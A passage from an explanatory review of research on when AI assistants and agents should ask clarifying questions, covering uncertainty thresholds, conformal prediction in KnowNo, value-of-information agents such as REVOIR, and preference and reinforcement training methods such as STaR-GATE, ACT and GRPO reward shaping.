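Even with an estimate of how much a question would burden the user, an agent still has to estimate how useful the answer would be, and it has to do so during the conversation. Developers can train a model to make this judgment, or they can leave the model unchanged and add a procedure that measures its uncertainty and determines when to ask. The second approach needs no training and can be applied to a new model immediately, but it depends on the model's own estimates.

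### Asking when uncertainty is high

In the simplest procedure, the model states its confidence as a percentage and asks a question whenever it is below a fixed level, such as 90%. One problem is that confidence can be low because the request is ambiguous or because the model doesn't know the answer, and the user can usually help only with the first.

Another procedure collects several answers to the same request and checks whether they agree. *CLAIM* compares asking one model repeatedly with asking five models once each. The five-model version flags a request as unclear if even one answer differs from the rest.

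| Test set | Requests that needed clarification | Flagged using one model | Flagged using five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN3 | 88% | 34% | 73% |
| ClariLM-test | 62% | 54% | 78% |
| CLAMBER | 50% | 31% | 61% |

A single model may make the same assumption every time, so its answers can agree even when the request has other readings. Five models disagree more often, but they flagged too many requests on two of the test sets. These totals also don't show whether either version flagged the right requests. When another model judged directly whether each request was missing something important, it disagreed with the five-model test in 28% to 52% of cases, depending on the data.

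Zhang and Choi designed a method called INTENT-SIM to distinguish ambiguity in a request from gaps in the model's knowledge. The model writes a clarifying question, then simulates the user's answer ten times. A smaller model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the method calculates the entropy of the groups. For example, a model asked to translate "There, on the trunk" might ask what kind of trunk the user means. If 60% of the simulated answers refer to a car and 40% to a storage chest, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If someone asks how many Grammys Whitney Houston has, and 80% of the simulated answers refer to awards won and 20% to nominations, the entropy is 0.72 bits. An agent that could ask only one clarifying question should ask about the trunk. The entropy for the Grammys request measures uncertainty about what the user means, so it stays the same even if the model can't recall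 how many she won.

INTENT-SIM was the best of four methods in four of six combinations of task and model, but none of the methods was very good. The researchers measured how often each method scored a request that would benefit from clarification higher than one that wouldn't. INTENT-SIM did so between 50% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it could ask for clarification on 30% of requests, it did better than choosing them at random in three combinations and worse in the other three.

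In the first version of their paper, from 2023, Zhang and Choi reported that asking about 10% of requests gave twice the improvement of random selection. In the results published in 2025, this was true in only one of the six combinations. The models were GPT-3 and Llama 2, so newer ones might simulate users better.

### A guaranteed success rate for robots

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) set the threshold differently in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Their system, KnowNo, controls robots that use a language model to plan. In one example, someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

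In KnowNo, the model lists four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off. If only one is left, the robot carries it out, and if there are more, it asks the person to choose.

The cut-off comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The researchers ran the model on 400 example tasks for which they knew the right action. Suppose they want the robot to succeed 90% of the time, and the model gave the right action a probability of at least 0.15 in about 90% of the examples. The cut-off is then roughly 0.15. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.7 and the metal bowl 0.2, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks.

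This guarantees the success rate even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, because the examples show how wrong they tend to be. Poor probabilities make the robot ask more often. KnowNo reduced the amount of human help by 10% to 24% compared with other methods. But the guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the examples and people answer correctly. People didn't always answer correctly in Zou and colleagues' product search.

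KnowNo's guarantee also counts all failures equally, whether the robot puts a mug on the wrong shelf or a metal bowl in the microwave. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time could therefore make mostly minor mistakes or mostly dangerous ones. A designer could require a higher success rate for dangerous tasks, but would need a separate set of examples for them.

### Why one threshold doesn't suit every task

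Dong and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two versions of 20 Questions. In one, the agent has to identify an animal from a list of 100 and earns 1 point if it is right. In the other, it has to diagnose a patient from a list of 15 conditions and earns 10 points for a correct diagnosis. In their example, the agent loses 0.05 points for each question in both games.

In the medical game, the agent was 90% confident after nine questions that the patient had irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong. A rule of stopping at 90% confidence would have ended the conversation there. The agent weighed the value of each question instead, so it continued to question 13 and changed its diagnosis to constipation. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, although it was only 55% confident. Under the 90% rule, it would have kept asking until question 17.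 The rule would therefore have led to too few questions in the medical game, where a mistake was serious, and too many in the animal game, where it wasn't.

The break-even formula, p > c/L, also sets a threshold, but that threshold changes with the cost of the question and the loss from a mistake. A designer who uses a fixed threshold has to find a new one whenever either of these changes, and perhaps whenever the model does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tuned a rule that made an assistant keep asking until its uncertainty had fallen by a set share of the maximum. When the assistant's answer was final, the best share was 85% for GPT-5.4-mini and 25% for a large Llama model. When users could correct the answer, the best share fell to 65% for GPT-5.4-mini but rose to 85% for Llama. The rise makes little sense, because an assistant that users can correct should need less certainty before it acts.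 The tuning may have fitted quirks of the model or the test data.

### Calculating whether to ask

The agent that Dong and colleagues published in January 2026 applies the value-of-information formula at each turn, using numbers from a language model.

1. The model gives a probability to each possible intent, such as each animal on the list.
2. It writes a few candidate questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
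3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each intent would answer. Combining these predictions with the probabilities of the intents shows how likely each answer is.
4. It imagines receiving each answer, estimates the probabilities again, and finds the best action.
5. From these results, it calculates each question's value of information and subtracts the cost. If the best question still comes out above zero, the agent asks it. Otherwise it commits to an action.

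Suppose the agent has narrowed the options to two and gives the more likely one a 60% chance. It expects "yes" and "no" to be equally likely answers to its question. It also expects that "yes" would raise that chance to 80% and "no" would lower it to 40%, making the other option the better guess at 60%. With the answer, the agent would be right 70% of the time on average, an improvement of 10 percentage points. The question is therefore worth 1 point in the medical game and 0.1 in the animal game. If asking deducts 0.2 points, the agent should ask in the medical game but not in the animal game.

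The researchers tested the agent on the two games, on choosing flights and on online shopping. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 on the two games. The scores combine ten animal games with one diagnosis, so that both kinds of task have the same maximum reward.

| Method | Animals right | Diagnoses right | Questions per animal | Questions per diagnosis | Score at 0.01 per question | Score at 0.05 per question |
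|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never asks | 1% | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| asks until it feels ready | 68% | 53% | 17.8 | 6.3 | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| asks until 90% confident | 59% | 65% | 8.5 | 6.5 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| always asks the maximum | 87% | 78% | 20 | 10 | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| value of information | 76% | 78% | 11.8 | 8.1 | 14.14 | 9.10 |

With a small penalty per question, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Always asking the maximum number of questions scored slightly higher than the agent, but that score fell by more than half when the penalty was large, while the agent still did well.

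It is less clear that the agent was responding to the size of the penalty for each question. The last row shows a version that assumed a penalty of 0.01 points. When the researchers told it the penalty was 0.05, it asked almost as many questions (11.5 per animal instead of 11.8) and scored 9.07. Gemini 2.5 Flash did respond, asking about half as many questions per animal (4.2 instead of 8.5).

On the flight task, the agent scored higher than any simpler rule with both models. It asked fewer questions than the best of those rules with GPT-4.1, but more with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the shopping task, it did no better than a well-chosen confidence threshold. Overall, Dong and colleagues report that the agent matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. That count seems slightly high, since their tables include five conditions where a simpler rule scored higher, although in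 two of these the difference was 0.02 or less.

They also varied the cost of a question more widely with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Cost per question | Best simpler rule | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
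| 0.20 | never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best simpler rule varies across the table, which supports the case against fixed thresholds. But in the last row, the value-of-information agent does worse than an agent that never asks. If its estimates were right, it would ask only when it expected to gain, so on average it shouldn't do worse. It must have overestimated the value of the answers.

### Allowing for corrections

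Dong's agent assumes that the conversation ends when it acts. REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published in September 2026, also takes into account what it would learn from a user's correction. It doesn't need a list of possible intents in advance. In the version for factual questions, the model writes up to five hypotheses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1.

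The model then drafts five clarifying questions and simulates how a user with each of the five intents would reply to each question. After each simulated reply, it updates the weights, drafts an answer, and scores how well that answer would serve the user. REVOIR also simulates answering immediately, receiving a correction from each kind of user, and answering again. It asks a question only if asking has a higher value than answering immediately, after subtracting the burden on the user.

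The researchers tested REVOIR on household tasks in which an agent prepares meals in a simulated kitchen. Each user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score is the share of preferences the agent satisfies. All the methods in the table used the same Llama model.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
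| reasons freely about when to ask | 36–37% | 2.3–2.4 |
| trained to ask | 43–44% | 9.5–9.8 |
| told to always ask | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 50–52% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 56–59% | 2.0–2.1 |
| told every preference | 66% | 0 |

When given complete preference profiles from other users as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the trained agent. It satisfied 59% when the examples also included the profile of the user it was serving, so 56% is the better guide to how it would do with someone new. In both cases it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as the trained agent.

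Much of the improvement came from how REVOIR represented uncertainty. The version in the table tracks each preference separately, so it can represent high confidence about the milk and low confidence about the drinks. Another version used the same rule for deciding when to ask but treated each hypothesis as a complete profile of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no more than the agent that reasoned freely.

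The factual questions tested whether assistants would ask less when users could correct a wrong answer. The table gives averages per conversation for a small Llama model. REVOIR's results depend on how many words the user is willing to read and write, so the table includes its results at the tightest and loosest limits.

| Method | Questions when the answer is final | Questions when users can correct it | Corrections | Questions plus corrections |
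|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, tightest limit | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, loosest limit | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| reasons freely about when to ask | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| asks until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 11.9 |

REVOIR was the only method that reduced the total number of times it needed the user's input. The total fell at six of the seven word limits but rose slightly at the tightest one, because REVOIR was already asking so little there. REVOIR was about as accurate as the assistant that reasoned freely, so the benefit was fewer interruptions. The other methods asked more questions when users could correct them, contrary to the case for acting first.

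### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a model that can reason at length could work out the value of a question by itself, without these methods. They ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort and let it decide when to ask. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its accuracy improved only slightly and unevenly. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

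Their explanation is that the models spend the extra reasoning on writing a better answer rather than on considering whether a question would help. This is plausible, and it fits the Qwen phone agent that considered asking but then found reasons to guess. But some of the decline may be sensible. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini listed the actors from several film and television versions. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers beat every method that asked questions, including REVOIR.

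That result depends partly on the scoring, which didn't penalise long answers. An agent making a purchase can't cover every interpretation of a request the way a long answer can. The three models are also small, and OpenAI describes its much larger GPT-6 Astra as more likely to ask than earlier models. More reasoning evidently doesn't make a model ask well by default, but it might if the model used it to compare asking with acting.

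### Probabilities the model makes up

REVOIR calculates its probability-like weights from scores for how well each intent fits the conversation, which can differ from how common the intent is. Newport in Wales and Newport in Essex both fit "a ticket to Newport" perfectly, so each could score 10 out of 10 and get a weight of 50%, even if four users in five mean Wales. The agent would then estimate the expected loss from buying the Wales ticket at 50 minutes instead of 20, and would sometimes ask when it should act.

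Dong's agent asks the model for probabilities directly, and the earlier comparison with its accuracy showed that these were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for animals. The agent also had a list that was sure to contain the right answer, which real requests don't provide. KnowNo's "an option not listed here" partly addresses this by letting the model express doubt about its own list.

Using one model for every step makes errors harder to catch. In REVOIR, the same model proposes the intents, simulates the replies, drafts the answers and scores them, so an intent missing from the first step is missing from all the others. A second model from a different company might detect the omission, for the same reason that five models disagreed more often than one in *CLAIM*'s tests.

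### Simulated users

These procedures use one simulated user to plan each question, and their tests use another to answer it. To see what happens when the two differ, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the user in the test inattentive, so that one reply in five was something like "Just go with your best guess." When answers were final, REVOIR still had the highest accuracy with both Llama models they tried. This is encouraging, but a user who gives no information is easier to deal with than one who confidently gives the wrong answer.

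The researchers also asked people to read some of the conversations and say whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. These readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. According to the researchers, six answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users might well have missed these mistakes.

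REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of its leading hypothesis, so a weight of 60% gives a 40% chance of correction. This in effect assumes that the user notices every mistake. For the Newport ticket, acting stopped being worthwhile once the user missed more than about 2% of mistakes. REVOIR could allow for missed mistakes by multiplying its estimate by the user's chance of noticing one, but somebody would have to measure that chance.

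### Computing costs

Before each real question, REVOIR simulates up to 25 replies, one for each pairing of five candidate questions with five possible user intents. With the small Llama model, it processed between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens (typically words or parts of words) per conversation, compared with 2,600 for the assistant that reasoned freely. At its tightest word limit, REVOIR used about four times as much computing as that assistant and asked half as many questions, with almost the same accuracy (0.537 compared with 0.541).

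Most users would accept this trade, because a few thousand tokens from a small model cost a fraction of a cent. But the user also has to wait while the model generates them. In a live chat, a ten-second pause to decide whether to ask a question may be as annoying as the question itself. The pause matters little for an agent that works on its own for an hour. The agent could also run the full calculation only when a mistake would be serious, and otherwise act without it.

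### Looking one question ahead

Both systems look only one question ahead, and the animal game shows how badly this can go wrong. At the start, all 100 animals are equally likely, so a guess has a 1% chance of being right. Suppose 40 of the animals are mammals and the agent asks whether the animal is a mammal. A "yes" raises the chance of a correct guess to 1 in 40, and a "no" raises it to 1 in 60. The average is 0.4/40 + 0.6/60 = 2%, so the question is worth 0.01 points. Any other split between "yes" and "no" would give the same value.

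If each question deducts 0.05 points, an agent that did this calculation correctly would never ask the first one. It would guess at random and be wrong 99% of the time. Yet seven well-chosen questions are enough to identify any of the 100 animals, and they would deduct only 0.35 points from a reward of 1.

Dong's agent avoided this trap because its estimates were wrong. At the start of one published game, it valued a question at 0.26 points, many times the correct one-step figure, so it kept asking and eventually found the animal. The two errors happened to cancel out there, but not at higher penalties per question, which probably explains why the agent scored below zero when the penalty was 0.20. More accurate probabilities alone could therefore make such an agent perform worse.

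On the household tasks, REVOIR may instead stop asking too soon. The researchers set the penalty for a question so low that it was worth asking if it raised the share of satisfied preferences by 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR still stopped after about two questions, having satisfied 56% of a new user's preferences, while an agent that knew them all satisfied 66%. It may have stopped because no single further question seemed to help, even though several together would have.

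Planning two questions ahead would fix some of these cases, but REVOIR would then have to simulate 625 exchanges before each question instead of 25.

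## Why ordinary training teaches guessing, and how preference data can change it

REVOIR recalculates the value of a question each time, which makes the user wait. A model that had learned when to ask wouldn't need this calculation. Developers already train models on preferences between replies, but the usual way of collecting those preferences may teach models to guess.

### Raters who see one reply

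Suppose ten people compare two replies to "When is the next train to Newport?" One reply gives the times for Newport in Wales, and the other asks which Newport the user means. Eight of the ten have Wales in mind. They see a complete, correct answer next to a reply that tells them nothing, so they prefer the answer. Even if the other two prefer the question, it loses by eight votes to two. The vote also doesn't measure how much each person has at stake. Answering the question would take the eight a few seconds, while the other two could travel to the wrong town, across Britain from the one they wanted.

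Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that models rarely ask because raters judge a reply by the conversation before it, while a question helps only a turn later.

The next step is less speculative. A common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of replies, a preferred one w and a rejected one l, and minimises

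Loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(w)/P₀(w)) − log(P(l)/P₀(l))])

P is the probability the model now assigns to a reply, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer sets. The part in square brackets measures how much more likely w has become relative to l, and training increases it. If w is the Welsh timetable and l is the question, the model becomes less likely to ask, regardless of how the user would have replied.

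*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) looked for this bias in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset rated by a language model. Questions appeared in 13.8% of preferred replies and 18.4% of rejected ones. These figures include every kind of question, even offers such as "Would you like to know more?", so they don't show how replies with clarifying questions were rated.

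The researchers then trained a small Mistral model on these preferences and had it play the supporter in 100 emotional-support conversations. As training continued, its clarifying questions coincided less and less with the points where the human supporters had asked one (a correlation of −0.78 across ten saved versions). An earlier stage of training, in which the model imitated example replies, had no such effect. Preference training didn't clearly make the questions rarer. They made up 0.47% of the model's replies before it and 0.93% after, both with wide margins of error, compared with 3.05% for people.

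Shaikh and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained on human ratings. After preference training, these models used an average of 7% fewer clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements with one training method, and 12% fewer with another. These averages don't separate out clarifying questions either.

More recent evidence fits the explanation without confirming it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise ambiguous questions but typically answer more than 95% of them directly. Something other than a failure to recognise ambiguity must therefore discourage them from asking, and it may plausibly be preference training. Raters' habits may not have changed much, since *InterMT* (2025) describes preference data for longer conversations as underexplored. But OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks more readily than its earlier models, so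 developers can evidently counteract whatever encourages guessing.

### Tests that reward a guess

Most tests of language models use complete questions and give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right would average 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". A clarifying question would also score 0, because nobody is there to answer it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews influential tests and argues that this kind of grading rewards bluffing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including the programming test SWE-bench.

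Changing the reward changes how much a model guesses. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a Qwen model received full reward for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. It then declined to answer 55% of the questions in one trivia test, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. Overall, it answered about 18% of the questions correctly and 27% incorrectly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

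These experiments concern knowledge that the model lacks and a user usually can't supply, so they offer only an analogy in support of the explanation for why assistants ask too few questions. They also don't show that preferences are the only cause. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed one family of models through its stages of training and counted confident wrong answers to 22,267 questions. The count rose from 63 to 258 after the model was trained to imitate example replies, before any preference training, and later stages raised it further.

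### Judging a question by what happens next

Zhang and colleagues keep the preference training but change how they label the pairs. They continue each conversation for one more exchange and judge the result.

Their example is the question "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, GPT-4 answered with soccer players, led by Cristiano Ronaldo, and Gemini answered with Joe Burrow, who plays American football. Suppose one user means soccer and another means American football. The model can answer "Ronaldo", ask which sport the user means, or ask whether they mean this season or a whole career. Both users would answer "this season" to the last question, so the model would be no surer of the sport and would still say "Ronaldo".

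| First reply | Soccer user | American football user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| answers "Ronaldo" | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| asks which sport | right | right | 1 |
| asks which period | right | wrong | 0.5 |

The score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. Asking about the sport scores highest. A direct answer wins any tie with a question, so "Ronaldo" ranks above the question about the period. If the model doesn't know what American football players earn, asking about the sport satisfies only the soccer user. Its score falls to 0.5, which ties with the direct answer, so the direct answer wins. Training on these labels therefore discourages the model from asking questions whose answers it can't use.

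The researchers used existing datasets instead of recruiting raters. Several people had answered each Google search query in these datasets, and the researchers took each distinct answer to represent a user with a different intent. A language model played each user. The test set, AmbigQA, had 788 unambiguous questions and 1,172 ambiguous ones, with an average of 3.7 answers per ambiguous question. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which compare the model's answers with the ones users expected.

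| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| always asks, from imitating examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| always asks, from single-reply preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| always asks, from outcomes a turn later | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| chooses, from imitating examples | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| chooses, from outcomes a turn later | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

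Among the models that always asked a clarifying question, those trained on preferences based on outcomes a turn later scored 4 to 6 points higher than those trained on single-reply preferences. This is good evidence that the preference labels affect how useful a model's questions are.

Some of the benefit of asking probably came from hints. Asking improved scores on unambiguous questions about as much as on ambiguous ones (from 25.4 to 38.3 with Llama 2), although the unambiguous questions had nothing to clarify. The simulated user knew the expected answer and could steer the model towards it. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still narrow the possible answers. Real users who don't know the answer can't give such hints.

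The models learned much less about when to ask. When Llama 2 could choose, it asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions. It was right about when to answer directly 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for asking equally often but at random. Its choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice. A separate model trained only to detect ambiguity reached 59.0%, but using it to decide when to ask produced slightly worse final answers.

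The model that chose whether to ask also lost most of the benefit of asking. It scored 24.3, while using the always-asking model for a random 56% of questions and the always-answering model for the rest would have scored about 28. Combining both skills in one model seems to have made its questions or answers worse.

### Keeping the questions that worked

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on its own most successful conversations. The tasks were everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, from invented users with detailed life stories. The training had five steps.

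1. GPT-4 reads the user's life story and writes an ideal answer to the request.
2. The model in training, a small Mistral model, doesn't see the story. It holds ten conversations of up to three questions each with a simulated user who does.
3. The original model, as it was before training, scores each conversation by how probable it makes the ideal answer.
4. The researchers keep the best of the ten and train the original model to ask those questions and then answer the request.
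5. The improved model holds new conversations about different tasks, and the process repeats.

The score for a conversation s is log P₀(g | t, s), where t is the task, g is the ideal answer and P₀ is the original model's probability. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and the ideal answer is vegetarian, a question that reveals the user's diet will raise the score, but one about their favourite film probably won't.

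After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks, a clear success for a small model in early 2024. Better questions may explain only part of the improvement. When the original model wrote answers from the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57% and then fell to 50%. The trained model had apparently also learned to make better use of what users told it.

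When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model only on questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When they trained it to copy GPT-4's ideal answers, it made up personal details the user had never mentioned, because GPT-4 had read the user's life story before writing those answers. Training the model on its own answers avoided both problems.

Later researchers improved on the selection step. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar score, based on the probability of the right answers, on their search questions. With Llama 2 it reached 27.2, compared with 32.8 for checking whether the model's final answer was right. With Llama 3 the gap was only 0.6 points. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) object that keeping only the best conversations throws away information about the others,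 so they weighted every conversation by its reward. They report major gains over STaR-GATE's approach in tests that included maths dialogues.

### Contrasting a question with an answer

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, built preference pairs in which one reply asks a clarifying question and the other answers. Their method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), needs conversations in which someone has already marked whether the assistant should ask or answer at each point. The preferred reply comes from the conversation, and the rejected reply comes from a Gemini model that the researchers told to do the opposite.

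Training starts with these pairs, but the model also writes its own reply. If it answers where it should have asked, or the reverse, its reply replaces the rejected one. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives a final answer. The whole exchange becomes the new preferred example if that answer is good, or the new rejected example if it is bad. So even when the model is right to ask, the exchange can be rejected because its question is useless or it misuses the user's answer.

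In one test, a user asked for a company's total liabilities, and the table of accounts had figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model trained only to imitate example conversations gave the 2019 figure, $909. The ACT model asked which year, was told 2018, and correctly answered $1,305.

The next table shows results for Zephyr, a small model, on PACIFIC, a set of questions about company accounts. "Choice" is an F1 score that gives asking and answering equal weight, so a model can't do well by always answering. "After asking" measures the final answers in conversations where the model asked a question.

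| Training | Choice, 50 conversations | After asking, 50 | Choice, 250 conversations | After asking, 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imitation | 69.0 | 43.5 | 86.9 | 56.7 |
| ordinary DPO | 59.4 | 35.6 | 87.7 | 57.4 |
| ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 | 89.6 | 62.0 |

ACT's advantage was large with 50 conversations and much smaller with 250. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that didn't continue the conversation to a final answer. With 50 conversations, its choices were almost as good (81.4), but its score after asking fell to 50.1. Continuing the conversation mainly taught the model to ask better questions and use the replies, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found.

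On a second dataset, of questions about short passages, ACT gave better answers than the other training methods but barely learned when to ask. Its choice score was 53.3 with 250 conversations. Ordinary DPO had higher accuracy, 88.0% compared with 86.2%, but its choice score was only 46.8. If 88% of the questions were clear, a model that never asked would get exactly the same two scores as DPO. On a third task, writing database queries, a model trained by imitation alone chose correctly 99.8% of the time. The researchers had made those requests ambiguous by altering clear ones, which may have made the ambiguity easy to spot.

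*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) later trained the same Zephyr model with reinforcement learning. On PACIFIC, the model scored 70.9 overall and 68.6 after asking, compared with ACT's 68.1 and 62.0. ACT's scores were taken from the ACT paper, so the test conditions may differ. ACT was also trained on only 250 conversations, while the newer method had a training set of about 15,000 examples. The comparison shows that a better model is possible, but not that the newer method would outperform ACT with equally little data.

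It is also unclear how much imitation alone can teach. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that imitation quickly taught a model when to ask, but answering correctly afterwards remained harder. However, when Li and colleagues had Qwen models imitate about 1,300 conversations, the models asked no questions on PACIFIC until reinforcement learning began.

### Cooperative users and free questions

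All three methods depend on simulated users who know what they want and say so when asked. STaR-GATE's win rate fell from 72% to 65% when a weaker model played the user, and peaked at 62% with another. Li and colleagues' model learned to ask for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions when GPT-4o simulated the user, but on only 46% when a small Qwen model did. The Qwen model's replies matched the user's supposed intent in only one of the eight cases checked. A model that keeps getting useless replies learns to ask less, and real users sometimes give useless replies too.

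ACT also assumes the labels for when to ask are right for everyone. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that what is ambiguous to one user may be clear to another. A travel agent in Cardiff who asks for a ticket to Newport almost certainly means the one in Wales.

None of the three methods explicitly penalises asking a question. Zhang and colleagues prefer a direct answer when it ties with asking, but if 99 users in 100 mean soccer, asking scores 1 and answering scores 0.99, so their labels still favour interrupting all 100. STaR-GATE rewards whatever makes the ideal answer more likely, however many questions that takes. In ACT, any penalty is implicit in the judgment of whoever labelled the conversations. A trained model can therefore ask far too many questions, like the agent that asked about five times as many as REVOIR on the household tasks.

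Mukherjee and colleagues explain that without a penalty a model could go on asking forever, since each answer improves its chance of being right. They suggest multiplying the quality of the final answer by a number below 1, once for each question the model asks. Suppose the multiplier is 0.9 and the answer's quality would be 0.80 with no questions, 0.95 after one and 0.99 after two. The scores are then 0.80, 0.855 and 0.80, so the model should ask one question. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model with a range of penalties, so a developer can change how readily it asks without retraining it.

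The simulated conversations also end at the model's first attempt to answer, so users never get to correct it. Suppose a model replies, "The next train to Newport in Wales is at 10:15. Did you mean the one in Essex?" A user going to Essex could correct this with one word, but the training counts the reply as a failure for that user, just as if the model had never mentioned Essex. These methods can therefore teach a model to ask first, but teaching it to state an assumption and let the user correct it requires a reward that covers the rest of the conversation.

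## Reinforcement learning that rewards useful questions

In reinforcement learning, the reward can cover the rest of the conversation. The agent practises whole conversations with a simulated user, software scores each one, and training makes the choices in high-scoring conversations more likely. Nobody has to write pairs of good and bad replies, because the agent tries out different behaviour.

In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times. Training then compares each attempt with the group:

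Advantage of an attempt = its reward − the group's average reward

The standard version also divides this by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose four attempts to buy the Newport ticket earn 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so training makes the first three attempts a little more likely (+0.25) and the last one much less likely (−0.75). The agent becomes more likely to repeat any question it asked in the successful attempts, whether it was a useful one about which Newport the user meant or a pointless one about seat colour.

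### How a bonus or a penalty changes what the agent learns

The designer can reward the result, the questions or both. Suppose the agent earns 1 for the right ticket and 0 for the wrong one. Its best guess is right 80% of the time when the request is vague and 99% of the time when the request is clear. If it asks the user and gets an answer, it always chooses the right ticket. The table gives the agent's average reward.

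| Added reward per question | Vague: act | Vague: ask | Clear: act | Clear: ask | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | always ask |
| +0.30 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 1.30 | always ask, and keep asking |
| −0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.70 | never ask |
| −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | ask only if the request is vague |

Rewarding only the result already teaches the agent to ask too many questions, because the reward ignores the user's time. A bonus for each question makes this worse, since a second question about something the agent already knows adds another 0.30 to the reward. A penalty of 0.30 per question teaches the agent to ask nothing and buy the wrong ticket one time in five.

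The penalty in the last row is c/L, the break-even ratio from earlier. Its value, 0.02, is right when a question takes 2 minutes and a mistake wastes 100 minutes. For the exchangeable ticket, where a mistake wastes 5 minutes, the right penalty would be 0.40.

A penalty can also make an agent stop asking questions before it has learned to ask good ones. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 and, early in training, only one question in ten gets a useful answer. Asking then raises the chance of the right ticket from 80% to 82%, but after the penalty the average reward is 0.77, compared with 0.80 for not asking. The agent learns not to ask, even though a good question would have brought a reward of 0.95.

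### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

*CollabLLM* (2025) rewards an assistant's reply based on how well the conversation goes afterward, using a simulated user for a set number of turns. This extends the method of Zhang, Knox and Choi, who looked one exchange ahead. A longer window can reward a question that helps only later, such as asking who arranged the Newport meeting. It can also reward a stated assumption, because the simulated user has a chance to correct it.

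The researchers tested rewards based on one, two and three future turns in document editing. They compared these with rewards based only on the current reply, such as a language model's rating of its helpfulness or its overlap with the target text. The immediate rewards did worse, even when they combined several measures.

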